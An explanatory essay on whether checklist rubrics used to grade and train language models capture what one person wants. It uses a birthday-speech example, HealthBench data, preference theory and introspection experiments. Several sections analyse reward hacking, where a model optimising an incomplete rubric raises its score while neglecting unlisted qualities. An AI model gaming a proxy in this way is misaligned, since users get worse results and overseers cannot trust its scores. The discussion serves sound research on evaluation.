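# Whether checklists of stated criteria can capture what an individual actually wants

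## What a checklist score is and what it stands in for

A rubric is a list of written criteria for marking a piece of work. Rubrics come from education, where they list which aspects of an essay to mark and describe stronger and weaker work on each. AI researchers also use them to grade what large language models write. The survey *The Rules of the Game* (2026) notes that in this field rubrics are often called checklists.

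A grader decides whether a response meets each criterion on the checklist. The grader, which AI papers also call a judge or verifier, is usually a second AI model. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reproduces a common set-up in which the grader receives a conversation and a single rubric item, with instructions to score only the last reply. The separate verdicts then add up to one number. A holistic judgement, by contrast, is one overall verdict from someone who reads the response without going through a list.

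Rubrics spread because much of what people ask of AI systems has no answer key. A program can check a sum or run code against tests, but it cannot judge whether a letter of condolence is good. A checklist breaks that question into smaller ones that a grader can answer yes or no, thousands of times if needed. The resulting score is a proxy, a measurable target that stands in for what the user wanted. The score may be reported to two decimal places, but how well it stands in for what one particular person wanted is much less certain.

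### From criteria to a number

Suppose Ines asks a chatbot for a short speech for her father's seventieth birthday dinner. She writes that it should be warm and have no jokes about his age. An AI model turns her request into four criteria and assigns points to each. The chatbot writes two drafts. Draft A is a smooth string of good wishes. Draft B describes the night her father drove four hours to bring her a forgotten passport, in a car "nearly as old as he is and just as stubborn".

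| Criterion | Points | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes under two minutes to read aloud | +3 | yes | yes |
| Thanks the guests for coming | +3 | yes | no |
| Tells a specific story about her father | +4 | no | yes |
| Makes a joke about his age | −2 | no | yes |
| **Score** | | **0.6** | **0.5** |

The last criterion has negative points, so a draft loses two points by meeting it. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, an open-source framework for this kind of grading, give the usual way of combining the verdicts:

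$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_{i:\, w_i > 0} w_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is the number of points for criterion $i$, and $v_i$ is 1 if the response meets that criterion and 0 if it does not. The denominator includes only the positive points, so a score of 1 means the response earned every available point and incurred no penalty. The framework sets negative scores to zero. Draft A gets (3 + 3)/10 and draft B gets (3 + 4 − 2)/10.

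Ines reads both and picks draft B without hesitating.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, instead word penalties positively ("The response avoids misinformation") and divide by the sum of all the weights. Ines's fourth criterion would then read "avoids jokes about his age" and be worth two points. The drafts would score 0.67 and 0.58, in the same order as before. An empty page would rise from 0.30 to 0.42 because it would now earn points for avoiding jokes as well as for being quick to read. It helps to distinguish presence criteria, which reward a response for containing something, from absence criteria, which reward it for avoiding something or for being correct.

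Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the grader the whole list and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10. That removes the need to choose an exact formula, but nobody can see how much each criterion counted.

### HealthBench, a rubric at full size

The best-known rubric benchmark is HealthBench, which OpenAI introduced in 2025 to test how AI models answer questions about health. It contains 5,000 conversations, each with its own list of criteria, and each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria in all, with a median of 11 per conversation, and that GPT-4.1 grades the answers. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that the physicians came from 60 countries.

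*OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) works through a case in which a clinician writes that a patient with haemophilia is still bleeding into a joint and has falling blood pressure. A response earns 10 points for telling the clinician within the first two sentences to call for help, 7 for mentioning fluids to support the circulation, and 8 for giving a specific dose of clotting factor. It loses 10 points if it fails to direct the clinician to emergency help. The response tested mentioned fluids, discussed dosage without naming a dose, and never told the clinician to call anyone, so it scored −3 out of a possible 25.

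Ravichandran and colleagues' pseudocode would raise this result to zero. According to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), the official protocol lets single conversations keep a negative score and clips only the average over all of them. This difference determines whether a dangerous answer can score lower than a useless one.

Physicians decided what a good answer contains, without input from the person asking the question. A high score is evidence that an answer meets the physicians' standards. When the question is about a haemorrhage, the person asking would probably want that too, but no profession has comparable authority over what Ines should say at her father's birthday.

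### Who writes the lists

Checklists written by experts are expensive. For *ClinConsensus*, physicians spent roughly 8 to 16 hours writing each case and its criteria, and other physicians spent another 2 to 4 hours checking it. All 2,500 cases together cost around 1.6 million yuan.

AI models write most rubrics, according to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026). For *Rubrics as Rewards*, two OpenAI models used reference answers to write a list of 7 to 20 items for each of about 40,000 questions in medicine and science. The models labelled each item as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and the researchers set the corresponding weights by hand at 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9.

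Automatically generated checklists resemble expert ones only moderately. In *Rubricon* (2026), the best automatic method reached an average correlation of 0.428 with human experts' rubrics across four benchmarks. According to Chen and colleagues, the checklists AI models write favour surface features, such as format and length, and neglect unstated constraints, such as whether a plan is feasible.

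Users seldom write the criteria on a checklist. Usually a stranger or a machine writes them, based on a guess about what somebody like Ines would want. Exceptions include *iRULER* (2026), a system in which people define their own criteria for revising a text, and *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (2026), which derives a list from one user's history.

Researchers now use these guesses to train models as well as to grade them. In rubric-based training, a model writes several responses to the same request (16 in the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues), and a grader scores each against the list. Training then makes the model more likely to produce responses like those that scored high. Models trained this way score better on HealthBench. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) lists 19 rubric-guided methods, 17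 of them dated 2025 or 2026, and the newer ones extend from text to images, audio and AI agents. Checklists are also still used for evaluation. In November 2026, *InclusionMed* (2026) reported results on a related benchmark, HealthBench Professional, adjusted for response length.

### Where the score and the want come apart

Ines prefers the draft that scored lower. At least five faults could explain this, and any one of them would be enough to reverse the drafts' ranking.

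The list may be missing a criterion. Ines asked for warmth, but none of the four lines mentions it, perhaps because warmth is harder to check than length. The list also has no line about whether the speech sounds like her. If that line were added, worth four points, and only draft B satisfied it, the scores would become 0.43 and 0.64.

A list can also be complete but have the wrong weights. Ines may care a great deal about the story and hardly at all about thanking the guests. With six points for the story and one for the thanks, draft B wins by 0.7 to 0.4. Weights are often the least justified part of a rubric. *GAPS* (2025), a rival medical benchmark, criticises HealthBench because its physicians gave no transparent rationale for ranking one element above another. The effect of weights on a total is also easy to overlook. In the reader study behind *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*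 (2026), three Korean undergraduates marked 24 AI essays and six student essays on a 100-point rubric, and the AI essays scored 18.35 points higher. The paper attributes the gap to what this rubric prioritises and, reasonably given so few readers and student essays, does not conclude that the AI essays were better in every respect.

The score also depends on how the grader interprets each criterion. The grader counted a remark about a car "nearly as old as he is" as a joke about her father's age. If Ines thinks the joke is about the car, the penalty should be removed and draft B scores 0.7. Experts often disagree in this way too. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 physician verdicts and found that physicians disagreed on whether a response met a criterion in 22.5% of cases, mostly where the response was neither clearly good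 nor clearly bad. HealthBench's AI grader agrees with physicians about as often as they agree with each other, which is reassuring if the aim is to replace an average physician. It helps Ines less, because only her own reading of "a joke about his age" matters for her speech.

Soft criteria are the hardest to grade. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, checked an AI grader's verdicts on 100 responses by hand and agreed with it about 91% of the time. The disagreements clustered in qualities such as completeness, specificity and clarity. Graders can misjudge even length. In a test by Rao and Callison-Burch on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations, the grader caught 70% of the responses that were too short but only 14% of those that were too long.

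A fourth possibility is that adding up points is the wrong way to combine the criteria. Ines may find a joke about age tasteless in a speech made of stock phrases and charming when it grows out of a story. No single number in the "points" column can then be right for both kinds of speech. A sum also lets small points elsewhere make up for a serious gap. In *ClinConsensus*, GPT-5.2 satisfied 52.1% of the criteria, but its score fell to 32.9% under a rule that gives no credit to a response meeting fewer than 10 of its 30 criteria. Some graders are stricter still and pass only a response that meets every criterion. The best model in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) did that on 40.4% of tasks. The right rule depends on what the answer is for and can't be determined from the list alone.

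Finally, Ines may really have wanted no jokes about age when she wrote her request, but changed her mind when draft B made her laugh. Without the fourth criterion, draft B leads by 0.7 to 0.6. When people's criteria change as they look at actual outputs, researchers call it criteria drift.

It is impossible to tell which of these happened from the scores alone, because they are 0.6 and 0.5 in every case. But each case needs a different fix. A better grader doesn't help if the checklist is missing a criterion, nor does a longer checklist if the person will change her mind after reading the drafts.

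### Wants that never reach the list

Criteria can be missing for different reasons. Some are missing only because the user didn't state them. Ines's parents are divorced and will both be at the dinner, so the speech shouldn't dwell on their marriage. She could have said so but didn't think of it. The chatbot could probably have found this out by asking a good question. Chen and colleagues devote a whole class of rubrics to expectations that users hold but never state.

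A tacit preference is harder to identify because it guides a person's judgement but they can't put it into words. Ines can tell at once that draft B sounds like her and draft A does not, but when asked what the difference is, she can only say "it's more me". Asking her again will not help much, but watching which drafts she picks from many pairs might.

Some preferences, which psychologists call "constructed", do not exist until the person sees the options. Before reading the drafts, Ines had no view on whether the speech should end with a toast or on a quiet line, so an interview the day before could not have revealed one.

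Stated and revealed preferences are two kinds of evidence for what somebody wants. A stated preference is what a person says they want, whether in a rating, a description, an instruction or a criterion. A revealed preference is what their choices or ratings of actual options imply. Ines stated that she wanted no jokes about age, and by choosing draft B she revealed that she would accept at least this one. Her choice doesn't settle what she wants or prove her statement mistaken, because it shows only which of two drafts she liked better that evening. She might have preferred a third to either, and she might regret the joke at the dinner.

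Three separate questions remain about any checklist for a single person. Could any list express what she wants, even if its author knew her perfectly and could add as many lines as needed? If such a list exists, can she supply it, given that she may not know what drives her choices or may not have made up her mind? And does the list still track what she wants once developers optimise a system against it? A list that works well for comparing two ordinary drafts may work much less well after a model has had thousands of rounds of training to raise the score. Such a model could learn to thank the guests in its first sentence and follow with a specific, well-told story that would suit anybody's father.

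## What theory says about incomplete and additive lists

A checklist can fail Ines even if its author knows her perfectly and the grader reads every line as she would. There may be no way to assign points to the lines that ranks the possible speeches in her order of preference, or leaving out a criterion may do harm once a system optimises the score. Economists and mathematicians studied versions of both problems long before checklists were used to grade chatbots.

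### When a sum of points is enough

The main condition for using a sum is preferential independence. *Reasoning With Conditional Ceteris Paribus Preference Statements* (2013) defines a group of features as preferentially independent of the others if a person ranks the possible settings of that group in the same order whatever values the other features take. If Ines prefers to have a closing toast whether the speech is long or short, funny or solemn, then the toast is preferentially independent of the speech's length and tone.

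Any preference that a sum represents has this property, because the points for features that two options share cancel out in the comparison. The reverse is harder to prove. In 1960 the economist Gerard Debreu showed in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* that independence is also sufficient for attributes that vary continuously, such as length or price. If at least three attributes matter to a person, her preferences are continuous, and every group of attributes is independent of the rest, then a sum with one term per attribute represents her preferences:

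$$U(x) = u_1(x_1) + u_2(x_2) + \dots + u_n(x_n)$$

Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* gives analysts a way to test only some pairs of attributes instead of every group. The number of pairs they must test grows in proportion to the number of attributes.

Independent preferences about two features don't determine how much weight each feature gets. Ines may prefer a speech with a story to one without, whatever its length, and a two-minute speech to a four-minute one, with or without a story. She would still have to decide for herself whether she prefers a four-minute speech with a story to a two-minute speech without one. *CP-nets* (2011), a paper on representing preferences in computers, makes this point about any two independent features.

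Checklist items are usually yes/no, and Debreu's theorem does not cover them. Slinko (2007), in *Additive Representability of Finite Measurement Structures*, explains that independence is still necessary in the finite case but not sufficient in general. According to *Notes on Separability of Preferences* (2023), an economist's working notes, it is sufficient for up to four yes/no features and can fail with five. Call the points for five features $a$ to $e$, and suppose a person's choices between pairs of speeches imply

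$$b+c+e > a+d, \quad a+e > b+c, \quad c+d > b+e, \quad b > c+e$$

The last inequality means that she would rather have feature $b$ alone than $c$ and $e$ together. A ranking of all 32 possible speeches can contain all four choices without violating independence. But no assignment of points to the features fits them, because the left sides would have to add up to more than the right sides, and both add up to $a+2b+2c+d+2e$. Adding up points can reproduce a ranking exactly when no set of its choices cancels in this way, and Slinko notes that no finite collection of such tests is enough for every number of features.

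This counterexample matters less than the more common problem that independence itself often fails. *On Graphical Modeling of Preference and Importance* (2011) describes independence as a strong property that is "therefore not very common".

### Jokes in a formal speech

A weighted sum can fail to represent what someone wants even when there are only two features. For example, someone might want jokes in an informal speech and none in a formal one. Let $f$ be 1 if the speech is formal and 0 otherwise, and let $j$ be 1 if it contains jokes and 0 otherwise. A checklist with weights $w_f$ and $w_j$ gives the speech $w_f f + w_j j$ points.

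- Among informal speeches, the one with jokes must score higher, so $w_j > 0$.
- Among formal speeches, the one without jokes must score higher, so $w_f > w_f + w_j$, which means $w_j < 0$.

No number is both positive and negative. Adding criteria does not help if the two speeches in each comparison score the same on them, because those points cancel. A more accurate grader does not help either. Ines's reaction to the joke in draft B may have the same form, with the story in place of informality.

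A compound criterion lets an additive checklist score jokes differently in formal and informal speeches. Suppose jokes earn 2 points, and a second criterion, "makes jokes although the speech is formal", subtracts 5. Jokes then add 2 points to an informal speech and take 3 from a formal one.

Compound criteria can reproduce any ranking over a fixed set of yes/no features. To find the weights, we number the possible speeches from least to most preferred, then shift the scale so that the speech with none of the features gets zero. Each single feature's weight is the number of the speech with only that feature. Each pair's weight is the number of the speech with only those two features, minus their two single weights. For larger combinations, we likewise subtract the weights of all the smaller combinations they contain. This takes at most one weight for every non-empty combination, or $2^n -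 1$ weights for $n$ features. Four features need up to 15 weights. Eleven, the median number of criteria in a HealthBench conversation, need up to 2,047, and the 30 criteria of a ClinConsensus case could need more than a billion.

Few people's tastes are likely to be that complicated. If features interact only in pairs, 11 of them need at most 66 weights, and the list for a person with a single exception needs one extra line. Some exceptions disappear when each request gets its own rubric, as in HealthBench. If the request is for a formal speech, for example, its rubric can penalise jokes. But this doesn't remove interactions between features that vary from one answer to the next, like Ines's joke and story.

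A vaguer criterion can also cover every combination. "Any jokes suit the tone of the speech" does so in one line, but the grader then has to do the weighing, and the result depends on the grader's taste. The vaguest list has one item, "Ines would like this speech", which is complete but is also a holistic judgement. A list can therefore express any settled ranking, but it needs either many lines or lines that leave the difficult judgements to the grader. If Ines has not yet decided how she wants the speech to end, she has no settled ranking for a list to express.

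The proof about jokes also doesn't show how often a plain sum is wrong. Suppose the same person prefers every informal speech to every formal one. The four possible speeches give six comparisons, and a list with −3 for formality and −1 for jokes gets five of them right. It errs only on whether an informal speech should have jokes. The psychologist Robyn Dawes made a related argument that crude weighted sums are useful for prediction.

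### One missing item

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses what happens when a system optimises a list that leaves something out. In its model, a person cares about $L$ attributes of the world, and a machine pursues a proxy that includes only $J$ of them, with $J < L$. More of any attribute is better for the person. All the attributes draw on shared resources, so once the resources run out, more of one means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The machine changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as the resources allow.

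If this process settles, every unlisted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above that value, the machine could reduce it a little further to increase a listed attribute, which would raise the proxy again.

In an example with three attributes, let $a$ be how vivid the story in Ines's speech is, $b$ how well the speech thanks the guests, and $c$ how much it sounds like her. Her utility is $\ln a + \ln b + \ln c$, so each further unit of an attribute adds less utility than the one before. The three attributes share a budget of 12. The checklist omits $c$, so the proxy is $\ln a + \ln b$.

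| $(a, b, c)$ | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 8) | 1.39 | 3.47 |
| (4, 4, 4) | 2.77 | 4.16 |
| (5, 5, 2) | 3.22 | 3.91 |
| (5.5, 5.5, 1) | 3.41 | 3.41 |
| (5.99, 5.99, 0.02) | 3.58 | −0.33 |

Optimising the incomplete list helps her at first, since both the proxy and her utility rise from (2, 2, 8) to (4, 4, 4). After that, the proxy keeps rising but her utility falls. When $c$ drops below about 1.07, she is worse off than before the optimisation began. As $c$ approaches zero, her utility falls without limit, while the proxy never exceeds $\ln 36$, or 3.58. Her utility is itself a sum, so the loss doesn't come from interactions like the one between jokes and formality.

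Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also identify exactly when such losses have no limit. For every level of utility, the feasible states at least that good must form a compact set, which roughly means that moving the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. When that holds and at least one unmentioned attribute has a low enough lower bound, fully optimising any incomplete proxy drives utility below any given level. Diminishing returns are a typical cause. One set of sufficient conditions is that utility and resource use are both sums of separate terms, every attribute uses at least some minimum amount of resources per unit, and the utility gained per unit of resources spent on an attribute never rises and shrinks towards zero as that attribute grows.

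The floor matters a good deal in practice. If the speech could not fall below 2 on sounding like Ines, optimisation would stop at (5, 5, 2), and she would still be better off than at the start. The starting point also matters, because from (4, 4, 4) even the first step towards a higher score makes her speech worse.

### Proxies that are always safe

That result assumes scarce resources. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) drop this assumption and ask whether an imperfect proxy can ever be completely safe to optimise. They compare policies, which are rules for choosing actions, possibly at random. A language model is a policy because it draws its replies from a probability distribution. They call a proxy "hackable" if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to the true reward.

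They find that when every random policy is allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if either the proxy or the true reward is constant and so rates all policies equally.

The simplest version of the proof uses a weighted coin. If a proxy is unhackable and neither reward is constant, some policy is best by both measures and another is worst by both. A coin tossed at the outset can decide which of the two to follow. Suppose that by the true reward a third policy is worth as much as a coin with a 60% chance of choosing the best policy, but by the proxy it is worth only as much as a 50% coin. A 55% coin then beats the third policy on the proxy but loses to it on the true reward, which is a reversal. Avoiding all reversals requires the two percentages to agree for every policy, which makes the two rankings the same. Skalse and colleagues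 extend the result to policies that choose afresh at each step, and to sets of only those policies close to the best one by the proxy.

The theorem assumes a finite environment, a reward that depends only on the current state and action, and a continuous range of policies. If the set of policies is finite instead, and they do not all behave alike, some unhackable proxy always exists that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. In one of the paper's examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which the owner values equally. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is safe because it never reverses the owner's ranking of two sets of clean rooms. A proxy that rewards only the attic is unsafe because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen. As a rough guide, omissions are harmless when all the omitted items together matter less than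 any single listed item. The missing line about whether the speech sounded like Ines easily fails this test, since it was worth four points, as much as the most valuable line on her list.

A single reversal is enough to make a checklist hackable, however small it is and however unlikely a training process is to find it. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. Their theorem rules out a general assurance that a higher score never means a worse speech, but it doesn't give the probability that Ines will get a worse speech.

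### Contracts, bonuses and Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law says that proxies fail when they are optimized, or in its popular wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant listed four mechanisms behind it in 2018. One is selection, since picking the highest-scoring of many drafts partly means picking the one the grader most overrated. Another is that a relationship found among ordinary cases may not hold at the extremes, as happens further down the table above.

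Economists have an older explanation for why lists leave things out. Contracts are nearly always incomplete, because nobody can foresee every situation, and drafting and enforcing each clause costs money. Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore built a theory of such contracts in 1986 and 1990. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield applied the idea to AI in 2019, treating the reward as a contract with the machine, though *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) describes their work as mostly a conceptual framework. If Ines's brief omits her parents' divorce, for example, a human speechwriter can still ask about the family or rely on ordinary tact, but a system that optimises a list gets no points for tact unless the list includes it or the grader gives credit for it.

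Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained in 1991 what pay by results does to work with several parts: people shift effort from the parts that are hard to measure to the parts that are easy to measure. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, restate this for AI. Their agent divides a fixed budget of effort among quality dimensions. It is partly driven by the evaluation, to a degree $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and partly by what the person really values. If $w_i$ is the true weight of a dimension and $r_i$ its weight in the evaluation, the agent acts as if the weight were

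$$\tilde{w}_i = \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda) w_i$$

with $r_i = 0$ for anything the evaluation does not measure. Compared with the true weights, the unmeasured dimensions always lose the most. Wang and Huang prove that, under their assumptions, the agent never puts more effort into an unmeasured dimension than would be best for the person, and puts in strictly less whenever every dimension would otherwise get some effort.

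The size of the loss depends heavily on $\lambda$. This example uses the three attributes from the table, with true weights of 1 each and evaluation weights of 1, 1 and 0. If the evaluation accounts for half of the agent's behaviour, the agent divides the budget as (4.8, 4.8, 2.4), and Ines gets 4.01 out of a possible 4.16. If the evaluation accounts for 90%, the agent divides it as about (5.7, 5.7, 0.6), and she gets 2.93, which is less than at the original starting point. Wang and Huang call reward hacking a structural inevitability, and it is inevitable in their model, but the resulting loss can be small.

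They expect the problem to grow when AI systems use tools. With $T$ tools, they assume at least one quality dimension for each tool and one more for each pair of tools that interact. Twenty tools with half of the pairs interacting would give at least 115 dimensions. A checklist that grows only in proportion to the number of tools would cover a shrinking share of them. As with compound criteria, combinations make a complete list long. This result depends largely on the assumption that each interacting pair needs its own measurement, but a single check of the finished product could catch faults in many combinations at once.

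### How far these results apply

The models assume that improving the listed qualities does nothing for the unlisted ones. Wang and Huang give each dimension its own supply of effort, and in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model the machine can lower one attribute to raise another. Economists also study tasks that help each other. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) describes this as complementarity, where effort on one task makes further effort on another easier.

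Complementarity can reverse the conclusion. Suppose each unit spent on the story also makes the speech sound half a unit more like Ines, because the story is hers. Her utility at (2, 2, 8) is then 3.58. Fully optimising the same incomplete proxy means spending 6 on the story, 6 on the thanks and nothing directly on sounding like her. This raises her utility to 4.68, close to the maximum of 4.85, so the missing criterion hardly matters.

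A correlation in ordinary drafts does not prove such a link. When people write speeches, a specific story usually comes from someone who was there, but a model can invent one.

A second reason for optimism is that an incomplete list can still help if it is optimised only mildly. In the table, the incomplete list helped as far as (4, 4, 4). *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a general version of this, called Goldilocks' law. Under a mild condition, any information about what a person wants, however little, is enough for some proxy, optimised to some limited degree, to do better than not optimising at all. Developers limit optimisation by stopping training early or by penalising a model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

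Marklund and colleagues are much less hopeful about unlimited optimisation of a fixed objective. They calculate a lower limit on the information a safe objective must contain and suggest that, for an agent running a company's software, this could mean millions or billions of terabytes. Their main theorem assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other, but they argue that the requirement is still enormous when similar outcomes share a value. Neither version is a good guide to birthday speeches, because both concern catastrophic outcomes and because someone who likes the passport story will almost certainly still like it with one sentence shortened.

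Goldilocks' law also gives no way to find the right stopping point. The proxy values in the table follow the same pattern before and after (4, 4, 4), where utility peaks. To locate the peak, a developer needs a separate measure of what Ines wants, such as her own choices between drafts. The size of the loss also depends on how much the omitted wants matter, whether they compete with the listed ones, how low they can fall, and how far training has already gone. Researchers can't derive these facts about an actual checklist from a theorem, so they have to measure the losses in training.

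Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. One is to hold every unmentioned attribute constant, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. This is safe, but it achieves nothing in the example, because with $c$ fixed at 8, the remaining four units are already in their best arrangement. It also requires the machine to protect qualities that nobody has told it about.

Their other remedy is to revise the list as things change. At each stage, it should contain the attributes that would give the person the most utility per unit of resources. At (2, 2, 8) those are the story and the thanks, where one more unit of either is worth about 0.5, against 0.125 for sounding like Ines. At (4, 4, 4) all three are worth the same, and the machine should stop. If it has already reached (5, 5, 2), sounding like Ines is worth the most and belongs on the list. This procedure guarantees improvement as long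 as the machine wastes nothing and moves slowly enough for the person to react. If the machine might waste resources, the only guaranteed protection against the worst case is to switch it off at once.

Revising a list therefore requires more of Ines than writing one once. She has to notice that the speech no longer sounds like her, and recognise that this is what now bothers her rather than the length or the toast.

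## Laboratory experiments on whether people know what drives their choices

Ines can tell that a draft doesn't sound like her without being able to say why. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, thought much of human knowledge was like this. "We can know more than we can tell", he wrote, and his usual example was that people can recognise a face among a thousand others without knowing how they do it. Such tacit knowledge leaves a gap in a checklist, but Ines might at least notice the gap when she tried to fill it. More awkwardly, psychologists later reported that people often give quick, sensible but wrong reasons for their choices.

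### Plausible reasons and real ones

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, described a series of small experiments on whether people can report what influenced them. In one, 52 shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody gave its position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked whether position had mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

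In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon". When they later had to name a detergent, the pair made them more likely to say "Tide". Across eight such cues, the share of students giving the target word rose from 10% to 20%. The students explained their answers by saying that Tide is the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

People also made the opposite mistake of citing influences that had little or no effect. The researchers gave 152 students an extract from a John Updike novel in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a passage about the baby's messy crib. Of the students who read the passage, 86% said it had increased the emotional impact, but students who never saw it rated the impact almost exactly the same. A reader asked to write a rubric for that story might well include vivid domestic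 detail, even though it had nothing to do with how moved she was.

Nisbett and Wilson's explanation is that people work out what would plausibly cause a judgement, much as an outsider would, rather than remembering what caused it. Richard Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by giving women a job applicant's file and varying five details, including whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent grades or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The women judged the applicant on four qualities and reported how much each detail had affected each judgement. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed what the effects would be.

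| Judgement | Correlation of readers' reports with actual effects | Correlation of readers' reports with outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Readers were right about what shaped their judgments of intelligence, where everybody knows that good grades count, but they made the same mistakes about what shaped their liking as people who had read nothing. If this held generally, a stranger or an AI model could write Ines's checklist about as well as she could. That checklist would be good wherever common beliefs about quality are correct, but poor at capturing whether she likes the speech.

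The evidence for such a strong conclusion is thin. Each correlation in the table compares only five pairs of averages. Each woman read only one version of the file, so the experiment could not show how the spilled coffee affected any one reader's opinion. Some of the women may have been right about what influenced them, even if they differed from the average. Nisbett and Wilson also admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports.

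*Unconscious influences on decision making* (Newell and Shanks, 2014) offers another explanation of the stocking result. Suppose a shopper examines the pairs from left to right and prefers each new pair unless it is worse than the previous one. If the stockings are identical, she will end up with the right-most pair. She chose by quality, as she says, and position affected only the order in which she looked. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes Thursday's. Nobody would say that the day of the week unconsciously influenced that choice. They also cite later studies in which people predicted their own responses better than observers did. According to the encyclopaedia article *Introspection illusion*, Wilson himself conceded in 2002 that the 1977 claims went too far.

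Even if the shopper was honest, as Newell and Shanks argue, her choice of the right-most pair of stockings doesn't show what she wanted, because all four pairs were the same. If Ines always reads draft B second, her preference for it could likewise come partly from the reading order, so experiments with pairs of drafts need to vary it.

### Explaining a choice one did not make

Experiments on "choice blindness" avoid the problem of group averages by examining how individuals explain their own choices. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons. Three times in each session, he used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph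 instead.

Participants immediately noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13%). Including every swap they later said they had spotted raised the total to no more than 26%. They were no better at noticing when the two faces looked very different. Three raters who did not know which photographs had been swapped found the explanations for the wrong face just as confident, detailed and emotional as those for real choices. Some participants praised a feature that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair after choosing a blonde woman. Other explanations still reflected the original choice, as when someone mentioned a smile while holding a picture of a solemn face.

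The effect extends beyond photographs. In *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall, 2010), shoppers tasted two jams or smelled two teas and chose one. Researchers then secretly switched the containers and had the shoppers sample their supposed choice again. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches, and no more than half even between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* applied the method to investments and pensions. It summarizes earlier work as showing that many people miss such changes even when researchers account for attention and engagement in the task.

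These were quick choices with little at stake, and someone who cares a lot about a birthday speech would probably notice if the chatbot swapped the drafts. The experiments also don't show that the original choices were arbitrary. Johansson and colleagues do not doubt that people can form detailed intentions, and they draw no conclusion about the mechanism. But the findings cast doubt on reasons collected after a choice. If a chatbot asks Ines why she picked draft B, she may describe what is good about draft B, whether or not that is why she picked it. Before a system turns her answer into a permanent criterion, it should check whether the criterion predicts her choices between drafts she hasn't seen.

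### How giving reasons can change a preference

Asking for reasons may also alter the preference itself. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, had 49 students taste strawberry jams that trained experts had ranked. Half wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating it, and the others wrote about their choice of university subject. According to the MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, the students' ratings correlated with the experts' ranking at 0.55 for those who gave no reasons and 0.11 for those who did.

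Wilson and Schooler think that analysing reasons draws attention to qualities that are easy to name, such as chunkiness, and away from others that had mattered more. But the students who gave reasons then rated the jams in line with those reasons, perhaps because they thought the experimenters would check for consistency. Most also tasted all five jams before writing about any, so they may have been describing a fading memory. Five students in an early version wrote about each jam straight after tasting it, and they agreed more with the experts, but five people are too few to prove much. Direct replications of this famous experiment are hard to find.

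Wilson and Schooler's second study more closely resembles the use of a rubric. They asked 243 students which courses they wanted to take. Some analysed their reasons, while others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less than those of students who did neither. Evaluating every attribute also made people see less difference between the courses. This may be because a long list draws extra attention to minor attributes, which a thirty-line rubric could also do.

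However, agreement with experts is a strange test of taste, because someone who loves the jam that experts rank last has made no mistake. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) accept this objection and use the better test of whether people are still happy with their choice weeks later.

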